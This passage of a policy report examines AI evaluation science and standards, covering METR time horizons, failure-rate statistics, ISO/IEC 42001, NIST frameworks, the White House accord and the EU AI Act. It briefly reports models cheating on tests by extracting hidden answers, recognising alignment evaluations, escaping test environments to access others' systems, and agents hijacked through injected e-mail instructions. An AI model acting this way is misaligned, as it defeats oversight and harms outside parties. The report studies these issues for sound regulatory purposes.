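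The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their absolute values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's measured horizon were 27 hours, its true horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A regulator who required extra safeguards above 40 hours could not tell whether the model was above the threshold, though the error would not matter much to a forecaster.

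METR's own corrections have had smaller effects. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. It explained that modelling choices matter more as models solve nearly all the tasks, because few tasks remain that can distinguish between models.

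Time horizons are also an uneven unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

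Some models also cheat on tests. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, according to METR (2026), the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR said the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts. A committee would have to decide whether a task completed by cheating counts as a success, a failure or no result before it could set a pass mark.

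### Why the measurement is getting harder

Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because METR has to find skilled people who will spend days on each one. Work that no program can grade is a harder problem. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

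METR rates newer models as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings are the opinions of a few experts at one organisation, and another panel might set the bar differently. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Results on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI models can complete with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use by their own staff. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times that found inside OpenAI and 41 times that found inside Google. These ratios are a commentator's own calculations and rest partly on converting other benchmark scores into time horizons. But OpenAI has also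 said that its models do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance.

### Would a second laboratory get the same answer?

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, therefore want standards to define reproducibility as stable measurements rather than identical outputs. A laboratory would fix the software versions and the starting values for random choices, then measure something such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. It would then vary the wording and the hardware, and report the range of refusal rates. A second laboratory's rate would have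 to fall within that range.

At present, safety test results can vary widely with small changes in wording or format. In a 2025 study that Perl co-wrote, cited by Levy and Perl, such changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5 to 20 per cent of cases. If a standard required 95 per cent refusals, a model could pass in one laboratory and fail in another even if neither laboratory had made a mistake.

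Government AI institutes have begun to study the problem together. In their first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1. In 2025 a larger group, led by Singapore, tested two openly available models in ten languages, including English and Telugu, with more than 6,000 prompts on five kinds of harm. Both people and an AI model judged the answers. The effectiveness of the models' safeguards varied by language, and so did the AI judge's agreement with the human judges. A pass mark based on English prompts and an automatic judge would therefore need further work before it could be used for Telugu.

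Secrecy limits which assessments outsiders can repeat. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026 and, according to Newsroom America, estimated a twofold speedup. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

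Test conditions are also still changing. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet access and reconsidered its test designs. These changes were sensible, but the safer tests may be less realistic, and their results may not be comparable with earlier ones.

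Agreement on reporting has come sooner. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) covers two voluntary standards. STREAM addresses how developers describe their evaluations, and AEF-1 addresses the independence of outside evaluators. These standards help readers judge whether two results are comparable, but they don't set a pass mark for a model.

### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

A performance standard for AI might limit how often a system fails. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, by the same arithmetic as for the Therac-25. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the total needed to about 47,000 trials. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 10,000 failures a day for a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day.

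A computer can ask a chatbot 30,000 questions overnight, so running enough trials is easier than it was for a radiotherapy machine. The assumptions behind a bound on the failure rate are harder to satisfy. If a tester writes 300 questions and makes 100 small variations of each, and all the variations of a question pass or fail together, the test has only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1 in 100.

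The bound also fails if people use the system differently from how the laboratory tested it. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 100,000 test questions but 1 in 100 questions at a particular hospital. A test of 30,000 questions has a 74 per cent chance of including no such request, in which case the system passes. At the hospital it would then fail a hundred times as often as the bound allows.

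Malicious users make this worse because they look for failures. Song and colleagues mention a recent system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release. Anyone who knew the trick could use it every time, even though a random sample of ordinary questions would hardly ever include Morse code.

The other danger is that a system behaves differently when someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that suspects a test may still behave as usual. But if a model misbehaved only when it did not suspect a test, and it suspected one in 96 per cent of trials, only 1,200 of the 30,000 trials would be informative,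 and the bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400. If the model recognised every laboratory test, no number of trials would give a bound on its behaviour in use.

### A certificate for a failure rate

In April 2026 Levy and Perl proposed a way to turn such calculations into a legal certificate. A public authority would fix the highest tolerable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must work. The developer would then run a statistical test, which outsiders could repeat without seeing inside the system. The system would pass if the upper bound on its failure rate was no higher than δ.

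One method estimates how likely an image-recognition network is to give a wrong answer, for example in a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The tester takes a picture of a pedestrian that the network has recognised and makes many altered copies, adding glare or lens scratches. For each copy, the tester records the highest score the network gives to a wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after rescaling, the tester can use the curve to estimate the probability that a wrong answer will score highest. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

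The proposal separates the value judgement from the measurement, whereas most AI rules mix the two, and anyone can rerun the test to challenge a certificate. But the braking case is only an illustration, since Levy and Perl did not test a real car. The method also starts with pictures that the network already classifies correctly, so a pedestrian the network misses in plain daylight doesn't count against it.

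The numbers are a bigger problem. Levy and Perl borrow a limit from aviation, one failure in a billion hours of operation. Their formula for the margin, Hoeffding's inequality, requires

*n* = ln(1/α) / (2δ<sup>2</sup>)

pictures even if the average failure rate in the sample is zero, where α is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. With α at 1 per cent and δ at one in a billion, that is about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> pictures. At a million a second, the test would take some 73,000 years. The 3/*n* method, adjusted to the same confidence, would need only 4.6 billion independent trials, but there would still have to be that many realistic road scenes. The aviation limit is also per hour, while the test gives a rate per picture, and a camera taking 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour.

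For software, aviation relies on DO-178, a process standard that requires developers to trace and check every step of their work. The industry does not use tests to show that it meets its own limit on failures, because that would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Levy and Perl's method is more realistic for modest failure rates on narrow tasks. For language models, its formal guarantee often fails even in a simple test with random typing errors, because the scores do not follow a bell curve. The estimates were still good in two cases where the researchers could calculate the true answer. In one, the method estimated that the model would withstand 94.44 per cent of the errors, and the true figure was 94.61. A gap of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters when the failure rate is about 5 per cent, but it is far too large for checking a limit of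 one in a billion.

### Who decides how much failure is tolerable?

Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which allows some deaths in return for mobility. They insist that neither engineers nor the developer should choose it alone, and call for public deliberation, after which bodies such as ISO could write the agreed figures into standards. They do not say who should set δ in practice, or how. In their account, no major jurisdiction has set such a figure. Some uses, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, also have no accident record to derive one from.

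Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard should define the tests and leave the thresholds to each sector, because a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A medical standard could then set the share of sick patients a program must detect. This works in sectors where the consequences of errors are already known, but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't belong to any single sector.

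For dangerous abilities, researchers can measure something closer to actual harm with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the AI. Such a study might show that a model makes novices 20 per cent better at a laboratory technique, but somebody would still have to judge how much that adds to the risk of an attack. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI does not ask for mandatory requirements but proposes developing good practice with companies first, which could later inform formal standards.

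NIST has ranked broad AI topics by how ready they are for standards. The table divides them more finely, by what a committee could measure now. "Ready for a pass mark" means that a sector could reasonably set a threshold and enforce it.

| What to measure | Ready for | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a narrow, fixed task, such as matching faces | A pass mark | The right answers are known, and large samples are available |
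| Ordinary security of the computers that run an AI system | A pass mark | Assessors already check logins, updates and access rights |
| Stability of a very small network under defined disturbances | A pass mark | A program can calculate the exact failure rate |
| How often a language model refuses harmful requests | A common method | Wording and language change the result, and attackers search for exceptions |
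| Length of software task that a model can complete | A common method | The trend is fairly stable, but the level can shift by a factor of two or more |
| How much an AI system helps people do something dangerous | A common method | Researchers can compare people with and without the system, but the link to actual attacks is uncertain |
| How developers report tests, and how independent evaluators are | A common method | Voluntary reporting standards exist |
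| Tendency to deceive or seek power | Neither | Researchers lack an agreed definition, and models may recognise the test |
| Quality of judgement in open-ended research | Neither | Scores depend on a few experts' opinions |
| Absence of a dangerous ability | Neither | A failed attempt to find the ability does not show that it is absent |

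## AI standards at ISO and NIST, 2017 to 2026

ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42, in late 2017. It first met in Beijing in April 2018, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation from March 2026, says that much of the international work on AI standards happens in SC 42. The presentation lists three purposes for such standards: agreeing on terms, setting norms for how organisations govern AI, and measuring AI systems. SC 42 published its main documents in roughly that order, and it has made much more progress on the first two purposes than on the third.

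### Vocabulary and risk guidance

ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, was published in July 2022. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Taken literally, this includes a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. The definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2024 requires the system to infer from its inputs how to produce its outputs, but allows the objectives to be implicit. NIST quotes four such definitions and concludes that none perfectly separates AI systems from other systems. The ISO standard came out four months before ChatGPT, and SC 42 has been working on an amendment to cover generative AI.

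ISO/IEC 23894 followed in February 2023. It adapts ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, to AI. It gives guidance but sets no requirements, so an organisation cannot be certified against it.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality. An organisation, such as a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, can get a certificate for it.

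The company first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its top management adopts an AI policy and makes named people responsible for carrying it out. The company then identifies its AI risks, decides which it can accept and plans how to treat the others. It must also assess how its software could affect individuals, groups and society. An applicant might miss out on a job, for instance, because the software misread a career break.

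An annex lists 38 controls, such as checking the quality of data, keeping logs, giving staff a way to raise concerns and telling users about incidents. The company must compare its own measures with this list and write a "statement of applicability", which explains which controls it uses and why it has left out the rest. One control requires the company to define and document how it will check that the system works, and to set criteria for doing so, but the standard doesn't provide any tests or a pass mark.

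Once the system is running, the company must audit itself at planned intervals, have top management review the results, and correct whatever has gone wrong.

### What the auditor checks, and what the certificate leaves out

A certification audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the documents to see whether the company is ready, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people do what the documents describe. For the ranking software, the auditor might pick one release and ask for its impact assessment, its test results and the name of the person who approved it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.

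Suppose the company's rule is to release a version only if women reach the shortlist at least 90 per cent as often as equally qualified men. The auditor can check that the company had reasons for this rule, ran the test and held back versions that failed. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum for this ratio, so a competitor that required 98 per cent could hold the same certificate. ISO 14971 gives makers of medical devices similar freedom, but regulators review many of those devices before sale.

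The certificate therefore describes an organisation and gives a buyer very little information about any particular model. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had received a 42001 certificate from Schellman, an American assessment firm. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These incidents do not show that Anthropic broke the standard, which allows for failures and requires a company to find and correct them. But nobody could have worked out from the certificate how likely such incidents were.

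A management system may still do some good. It makes it harder for a company to release a product without considering whom it might harm, and it leaves records that investigators can use later. The benefit would be hard to measure because careful companies are probably more likely to seek certificates, as with Cyber Essentials. The European standards bodies did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for the EU's AI Act, partly because the Act regulates products.

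### Rules for certifiers and standards for testing

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds to the general rules for certifiers, for example on what auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. It came out in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so Anthropic and other early applicants were certified before SC 42 had finished these rules. Another project, ISO/IEC 42007, deals with conformity-assessment schemes for AI more broadly.

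SC 42 has made less progress on tests. The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI, which it is writing jointly with the committee for software testing, was still incomplete in 2026. An overview appeared in 2025 as a Technical Specification, not a full standard. In March 2026 NIST listed two parts of the series among the projects its staff contribute to. Both cover red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

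Other projects on NIST's list cover metrics for classification and language tasks. Classification is easier to measure because the right answers are known. A red-teaming standard can specify who takes part, how long they try and what they record, but a different team might still find a different number of faults. ISO and IEC can make red-teaming results more comparable, but they can't say how many faults are too many.

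### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress asked for one in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The framework is voluntary and, like NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, describes broad outcomes instead of setting pass marks. It groups the work into four functions. Map covers working out who will use an AI system and whom it could harm. Measure covers testing the system for those harms, and Manage covers deciding which problems to deal with first and how. Govern covers the responsibilities and rules that keep the other three going.

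In the Framework, NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. It acknowledges that experts lack agreed, reliable ways to measure many AI risks, and it advises organisations to record the risks they will not or cannot measure. This is useful advice for an unsettled science because readers can then see what the tests left out, which a single overall score would hide.

The Framework has influenced formal standards, some of which refer to it, and NIST publishes "crosswalks" that match its parts to those of other documents. NIST can change the Framework without a vote of national standards bodies, so the agency can update it quickly when the science improves, but a new administration can also have it rewritten quickly. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The requested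 revisions reflect a change of government policy, not better measurement. According to NIST (2026), a revised version was still to come in March 2026.

### Which topics are ready?

In 2024 NIST ranked AI topics by how urgently people need standards for them and how ready each topic is for standardization. NIST still used the ranking in 2026.

| NIST's judgement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready for standardisation | Terminology; methods and metrics for testing; security and privacy; transparency between the organisations that build and use AI |
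| Needed, but requires more scientific work or maturity | Energy use; conformity assessment; datasets for testing |
| Needed, but requires significant foundational work | Interpretability and explainability; design of human–AI interaction for decision-making |

Testing methods are in the top group. Yet when NIST began preparing a draft standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), it announced that the draft "will not focus on specific TEVV methods". The draft is to provide a general framework in which each organisation defines its own requirements and objectives.

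NIST's stated reason for this is that it adjusted its topics to limit overlap with existing projects. SC 42 is already working on metrics and red-teaming, so a second set of methods might only confuse people. That reason is sensible but does not fully explain the choice, since SC 42's projects don't cover every property that people want to test.

Another reason may be that most tests of language models combine a method with a dataset of questions, and NIST's ranking puts datasets for testing in the second group. If the questions are not ready for standardisation, most complete tests aren't either. The general procedure is ready, which includes stating what a test should measure, choosing a sample and reporting the uncertainty. "Testing" is also a broad heading that covers tasks as different as matching faces and detecting deception.

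NIST has put more detailed advice on testing into guidelines, which it can revise by itself. In early 2026 it consulted on AI 800-2, draft guidelines on making automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST also lists documents on statistical models for evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release. Guidelines seem a reasonable way to handle methods that may change within a year. As with the Cybersecurity Framework, the drawback is that a company could choose undemanding tests and still comply.

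Conformity assessment is in the second group, although certifiers were already issuing 42001 certificates by the end of 2024. Those certificates cover management systems, which auditors have decades of experience assessing, but auditors have very little experience checking whether a model is safe.

### Zero drafts

The testing draft is part of a pilot project that NIST began in 2025. Companies and researchers had told NIST that they needed AI standards quickly and that the work needed experts who don't normally sit on standards committees. Consulting more people usually takes longer, so the two demands are hard to meet together.

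NIST prepares a "zero draft", a thorough first text, before a standards body starts a formal project. It proposes topics and asks the public which to choose and what each draft should cover. For each chosen topic, it publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft, revises it and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. Anyone can comment by e-mail, without joining a national committee or attending its meetings. The drafting also does not count toward the standards body's deadline, which is normally 36 months at ISO and IEC.

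NIST offered four topics and chose two, testing and documentation. In July 2026 it released the first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, with comments due by 16 September. The draft lists the information that developers should or could publish about their models and datasets. Documentation is a good subject for an early standard because people can agree on what a developer ought to disclose before they agree on what counts as a good result, although complete documentation may still contain poor evidence. The testing draft was still an outline at the end of July.

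The pilot has not yet shown that it saves time. It took about 16 months to produce one full draft. If NIST submitted that text in early 2027 and a committee then used its full 36 months, the standard would appear in about 2030. NIST says that the drafts are ultimately its own proposals and will probably change, but a complete first draft may have more influence than that status suggests, because amending a text is easier than starting again. Other countries' experts may examine the drafts closely, since under the AI Action Plan American officials are to use standards bodies to promote approaches that "reflect American values".

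### Standards for AI agents

On 17 February 2026 NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. An AI agent is a program that can carry out tasks by itself, such as managing e-mail or shopping. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, leads the work. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the main reason as concern that agents will spread slowly if people do not trust them or if the agents cannot work with other systems.

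NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry-led standards, open protocols through which agents and other software communicate, and research on security and identity. Identity matters when, for example, an agent asks a bank to make a payment, because the bank needs to know whose agent it is and whether that person allowed the payment. NIST describes its contribution to standards as holding technical meetings, finding gaps and writing voluntary guidelines for industry to build on. The initiative set no safety criterion at launch. NIST's request for information on agent security drew about 400 responses.

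The security research may produce something more measurable. CAISI built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files and tested whether outsiders could hijack an agent working there, for example by hiding instructions in an e-mail the agent reads. NIST found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt. It therefore built a program that keeps varying and improving its attacks, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. Like the EU's EUCC scheme, this grades a product by the strength of the attack it survives. The grade would hold only until someone wrote a better attack program, so a standard would need to specify which attacks the testers used and when.

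### Company frameworks compared with ISO's risk standards

The leading AI companies have meanwhile written their own criteria. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, several of them committed to publishing safety frameworks. In a typical framework, the company names a danger, such as help with making biological weapons, and describes a level of ability at which a model would become much more dangerous. The company tests its models for that ability and promises to apply particular safeguards once a model reaches that level.

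Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards. They found that the companies were ahead of the standards in some ways. Some frameworks provide for reporting serious incidents and some for outside testing, which the general risk standards rarely cover. Anthropic and Microsoft run a quick check first and a thorough one only if the quick one finds warning signs, which saves effort when there are many dangers to assess. The companies also describe safeguards specific to AI, such as releasing a model in stages.

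The standards are stronger on how an organisation finds its risks. ISO 31000 describes a broad search that covers sources of harm, possible events, the people they could affect and the limits of what the organisation knows. Company frameworks mostly start from a fixed list of dangers. OpenAI includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes a framework easier to apply, but it could exclude a serious danger just because nobody has a good test for it. Meta's criteria are similar but do not require a risk to be measurable. NIST's advice to record unmeasured risks would at least keep such dangers in view.

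The most important difference concerns thresholds. In ISO 14971, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Company thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, and Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rarely explain how those abilities translate into probability and severity. The missing steps are clear from a simple estimate. Suppose that *N* groups a year attempt an attack, that a model raises each group's chance of success from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub>, and that a successful attack kills *S* people. The expected number of extra deaths a year is

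*N* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × *S*.

If there are 20 attempted attacks a year (*N*), AI raises the chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent, and each successful attack kills 500 people (*S*), the expected increase is 20 × 0.02 × 500 = 200 deaths a year. With only two attempts a year, it is 20. An uplift study can help to estimate the rise in the chance of success, but estimating *N* and *S* requires analysis of who might attack and how, and companies rarely publish that analysis. Without all three figures, nobody can tell whether a "high" threshold for biology represents the same risk as a "high" threshold for hacking, or whether either risk is acceptable.

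The companies have a reasonable defence, because there are few past cases from which to estimate *N* or *S* for a new kind of attack. An invented number can be worse than none, as the 10<sup>−11</sup> in the safety analysis of the Therac-25 was. Companies can at least test against a threshold based on ability. Ziosi and colleagues want companies to justify their thresholds, say how uncertain they are and show how test results lead to a judgement about risk, but they don't insist on numbers either.

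They also recommend that future standards make top management responsible for risk, separate that job from oversight, and cover the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Microsoft, for example, compares a model's risk before and after adding safeguards. Companies can revise their frameworks without waiting for a committee, which helps them keep up with new models but also lets a company relax a threshold that one of its models is about to cross.

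### The White House accord and its minimum standards

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI. The two-page accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Duball describes the approach as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

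According to Mascellino, the accord sets out four layers of protection. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees everything. The original text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed some dates with the administration's task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls. By 31 January 2027 they must have "minimum internal standards" in place for the controls, and they aim to have held the board committee's first meeting.

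The companies themselves are responsible for these standards. They agreed in the accord to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but the published commitments do not specify whether they will write one common text or six separate ones. Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Whoever drafts them, the results won't be technical standards in ISO's sense, because no recognised body will have approved them by consensus. The companies have only 59 days from 3 December to the deadline, while a single ISO vote on an enquiry draft takes twelve weeks.

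Little is known about what the standards will contain. The accord mentions risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This requirement responds to the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models got out of their test environments. Its current wording would fail ISO's rule that requirements must be objectively verifiable, because people may disagree about what counts as unexpected.

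An auditor could judge a more specific control quite well. Suppose a company's standard requires its systems to block every unapproved connection from a test environment and alert staff within five minutes. The auditor could make 300 unapproved attempts of different kinds. If the controls caught all of them, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 1 per cent of attempts of those kinds. This is easier than testing the model itself, because the auditor doesn't have to wait for a model to misbehave or worry that it has recognised the test. The result would not cover a route that the model found but the auditor had not considered. If a company's standard requires only that staff "monitor alignment", the auditor can check that somebody does so but not whether the monitoring would detect anything.

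The auditors' independence is another problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work. As head of the firm that certified Anthropic, she would gain from rules that favour accredited auditors, but her criticism is sound, because two companies could meet the commitment with audits of very different quality. The deadlines make this worse, because companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the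 auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Financial auditing is a partial model, since accountants have long checked whether a company's internal controls exist and work. Desai mentions a new service that combines this kind of check with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Frequent retesting suits software that changes often and avoids the problem with the Windows 2000 certificate, which stayed valid for years after the tested version had become unsafe.

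The minimum standards could also last longer than the companies writing them intend. The signatories accepted in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. If Congress did so, it might well start from whatever the companies had written by January.

NIST has no assigned task in the accord's four layers or the December deadlines. It could still supply much of the technical material, including its guidelines on evaluations and CAISI's work on hijacked agents. Agreements with leading AI companies also let CAISI staff examine models before and after release and try to break their safeguards. But CAISI shares those results confidentially, so an outside auditor would probably see them only with the company's permission.

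## European standards for the AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It places duties on companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps police identify suspects. Most of these duties do not apply yet, partly because companies were supposed to meet them by following technical standards that Europe's standards bodies have not finished.

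### Essential requirements and the presumption of conformity

The Act follows a method the EU has used for product safety since 1985. The law states "essential requirements" in general terms, and standards supply the technical detail. EU law on toys, for example, says that toys for children under three must not have parts small enough to choke on, and a standard describes a small cylinder that no part may fit inside.

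The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the procedure for setting standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a request to one or more of three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Their experts draft a standard, and the national standards bodies put it out for public comment and vote on it. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

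Citation gives the standard a presumption of conformity, so whoever follows it is taken to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. For example, when a company has followed a cited standard for a program that ranks job applicants, an authority that suspects the program is too inaccurate has to show that it breaks the law. Otherwise, the company has to show that the program complies. An annex to each harmonised standard lists which clauses correspond to which parts of the law, and the presumption applies only to those parts.

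Companies may ignore a harmonised standard and prove compliance in some other way, but they can then lose the option of assessing their own products. A toymaker may usually assess its own toy if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If the toy contains a high-risk AI system, the amended Act allows this only if harmonised standards, or substitutes issued by the Commission, also cover everything the Act requires of that system. Until such standards or substitutes exist, an outside body must assess the toy.

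### What Article 15 leaves to the committee

Article 15 of the Act leaves much of the detail to the standards. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Suppliers must state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist attackers who, for example, tamper with its training data or design inputs that cause it to make mistakes.

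The article contains no figures or tests. In it, the legislators asked the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods, so they evidently knew that some were missing.

A committee could build on NIST's face recognition tests to set a standard for a police program that looks for a face in a crowd. It would have much more trouble with a program that ranks job applicants, because nobody has a list of the right answers and past hiring decisions include managers' mistakes and prejudices. Robustness is harder still for systems built on language models, because small differences in wording can change their test results. A general standard has to cover all of these systems, so it can hardly set one pass mark. It can require each company to choose a measure, justify it and report the result, but then the company decides what "appropriate" means.

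Setting any pass mark would also involve a value judgement, for example about how many innocent people the police may stop for each suspect they find. When the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the standards in September 2025, she noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

### Two meanings of risk

European bodies often save time by adopting an international standard. Article 17 of the Act requires suppliers to have a quality management system, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was already available. But according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. The Commission later ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" over what risk means and what the management system is for.

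ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own. The AI Act, which is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, instead defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as ISO 14971 does for medical devices. If the ranking software wrongly rejects 50 disabled applicants a year and only one complains, the risk to the company may be small even though all 50 applicants were harmed.

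The two approaches overlap, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society. A careful company might find the problem under either approach. However, the ISO standard lets the company decide how much the problem matters, while a quality management system under Article 17 has to ensure that the company complies with the Act.

### JTC 21 and its deadlines

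CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the Act. The Commission made its first formal request for standards in 2023, while the legislators were still negotiating, and asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. In 2025 it replaced the request with one that matched the final law. The new request was based on Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the AI systems themselves, and also covered standards on quality management and conformity assessment.

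In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company. The officials found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

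These conditions are reasonable for a document that changes the burden of proof in law, but they are hard to meet in a field with few reproducible tests. They probably explain part of the delay. The early start also caused difficulties because JTC 21 had to draft standards for a law whose wording was still changing.

JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline. When it met in Copenhagen that November, the Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards", according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

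### Faster drafting by fewer people

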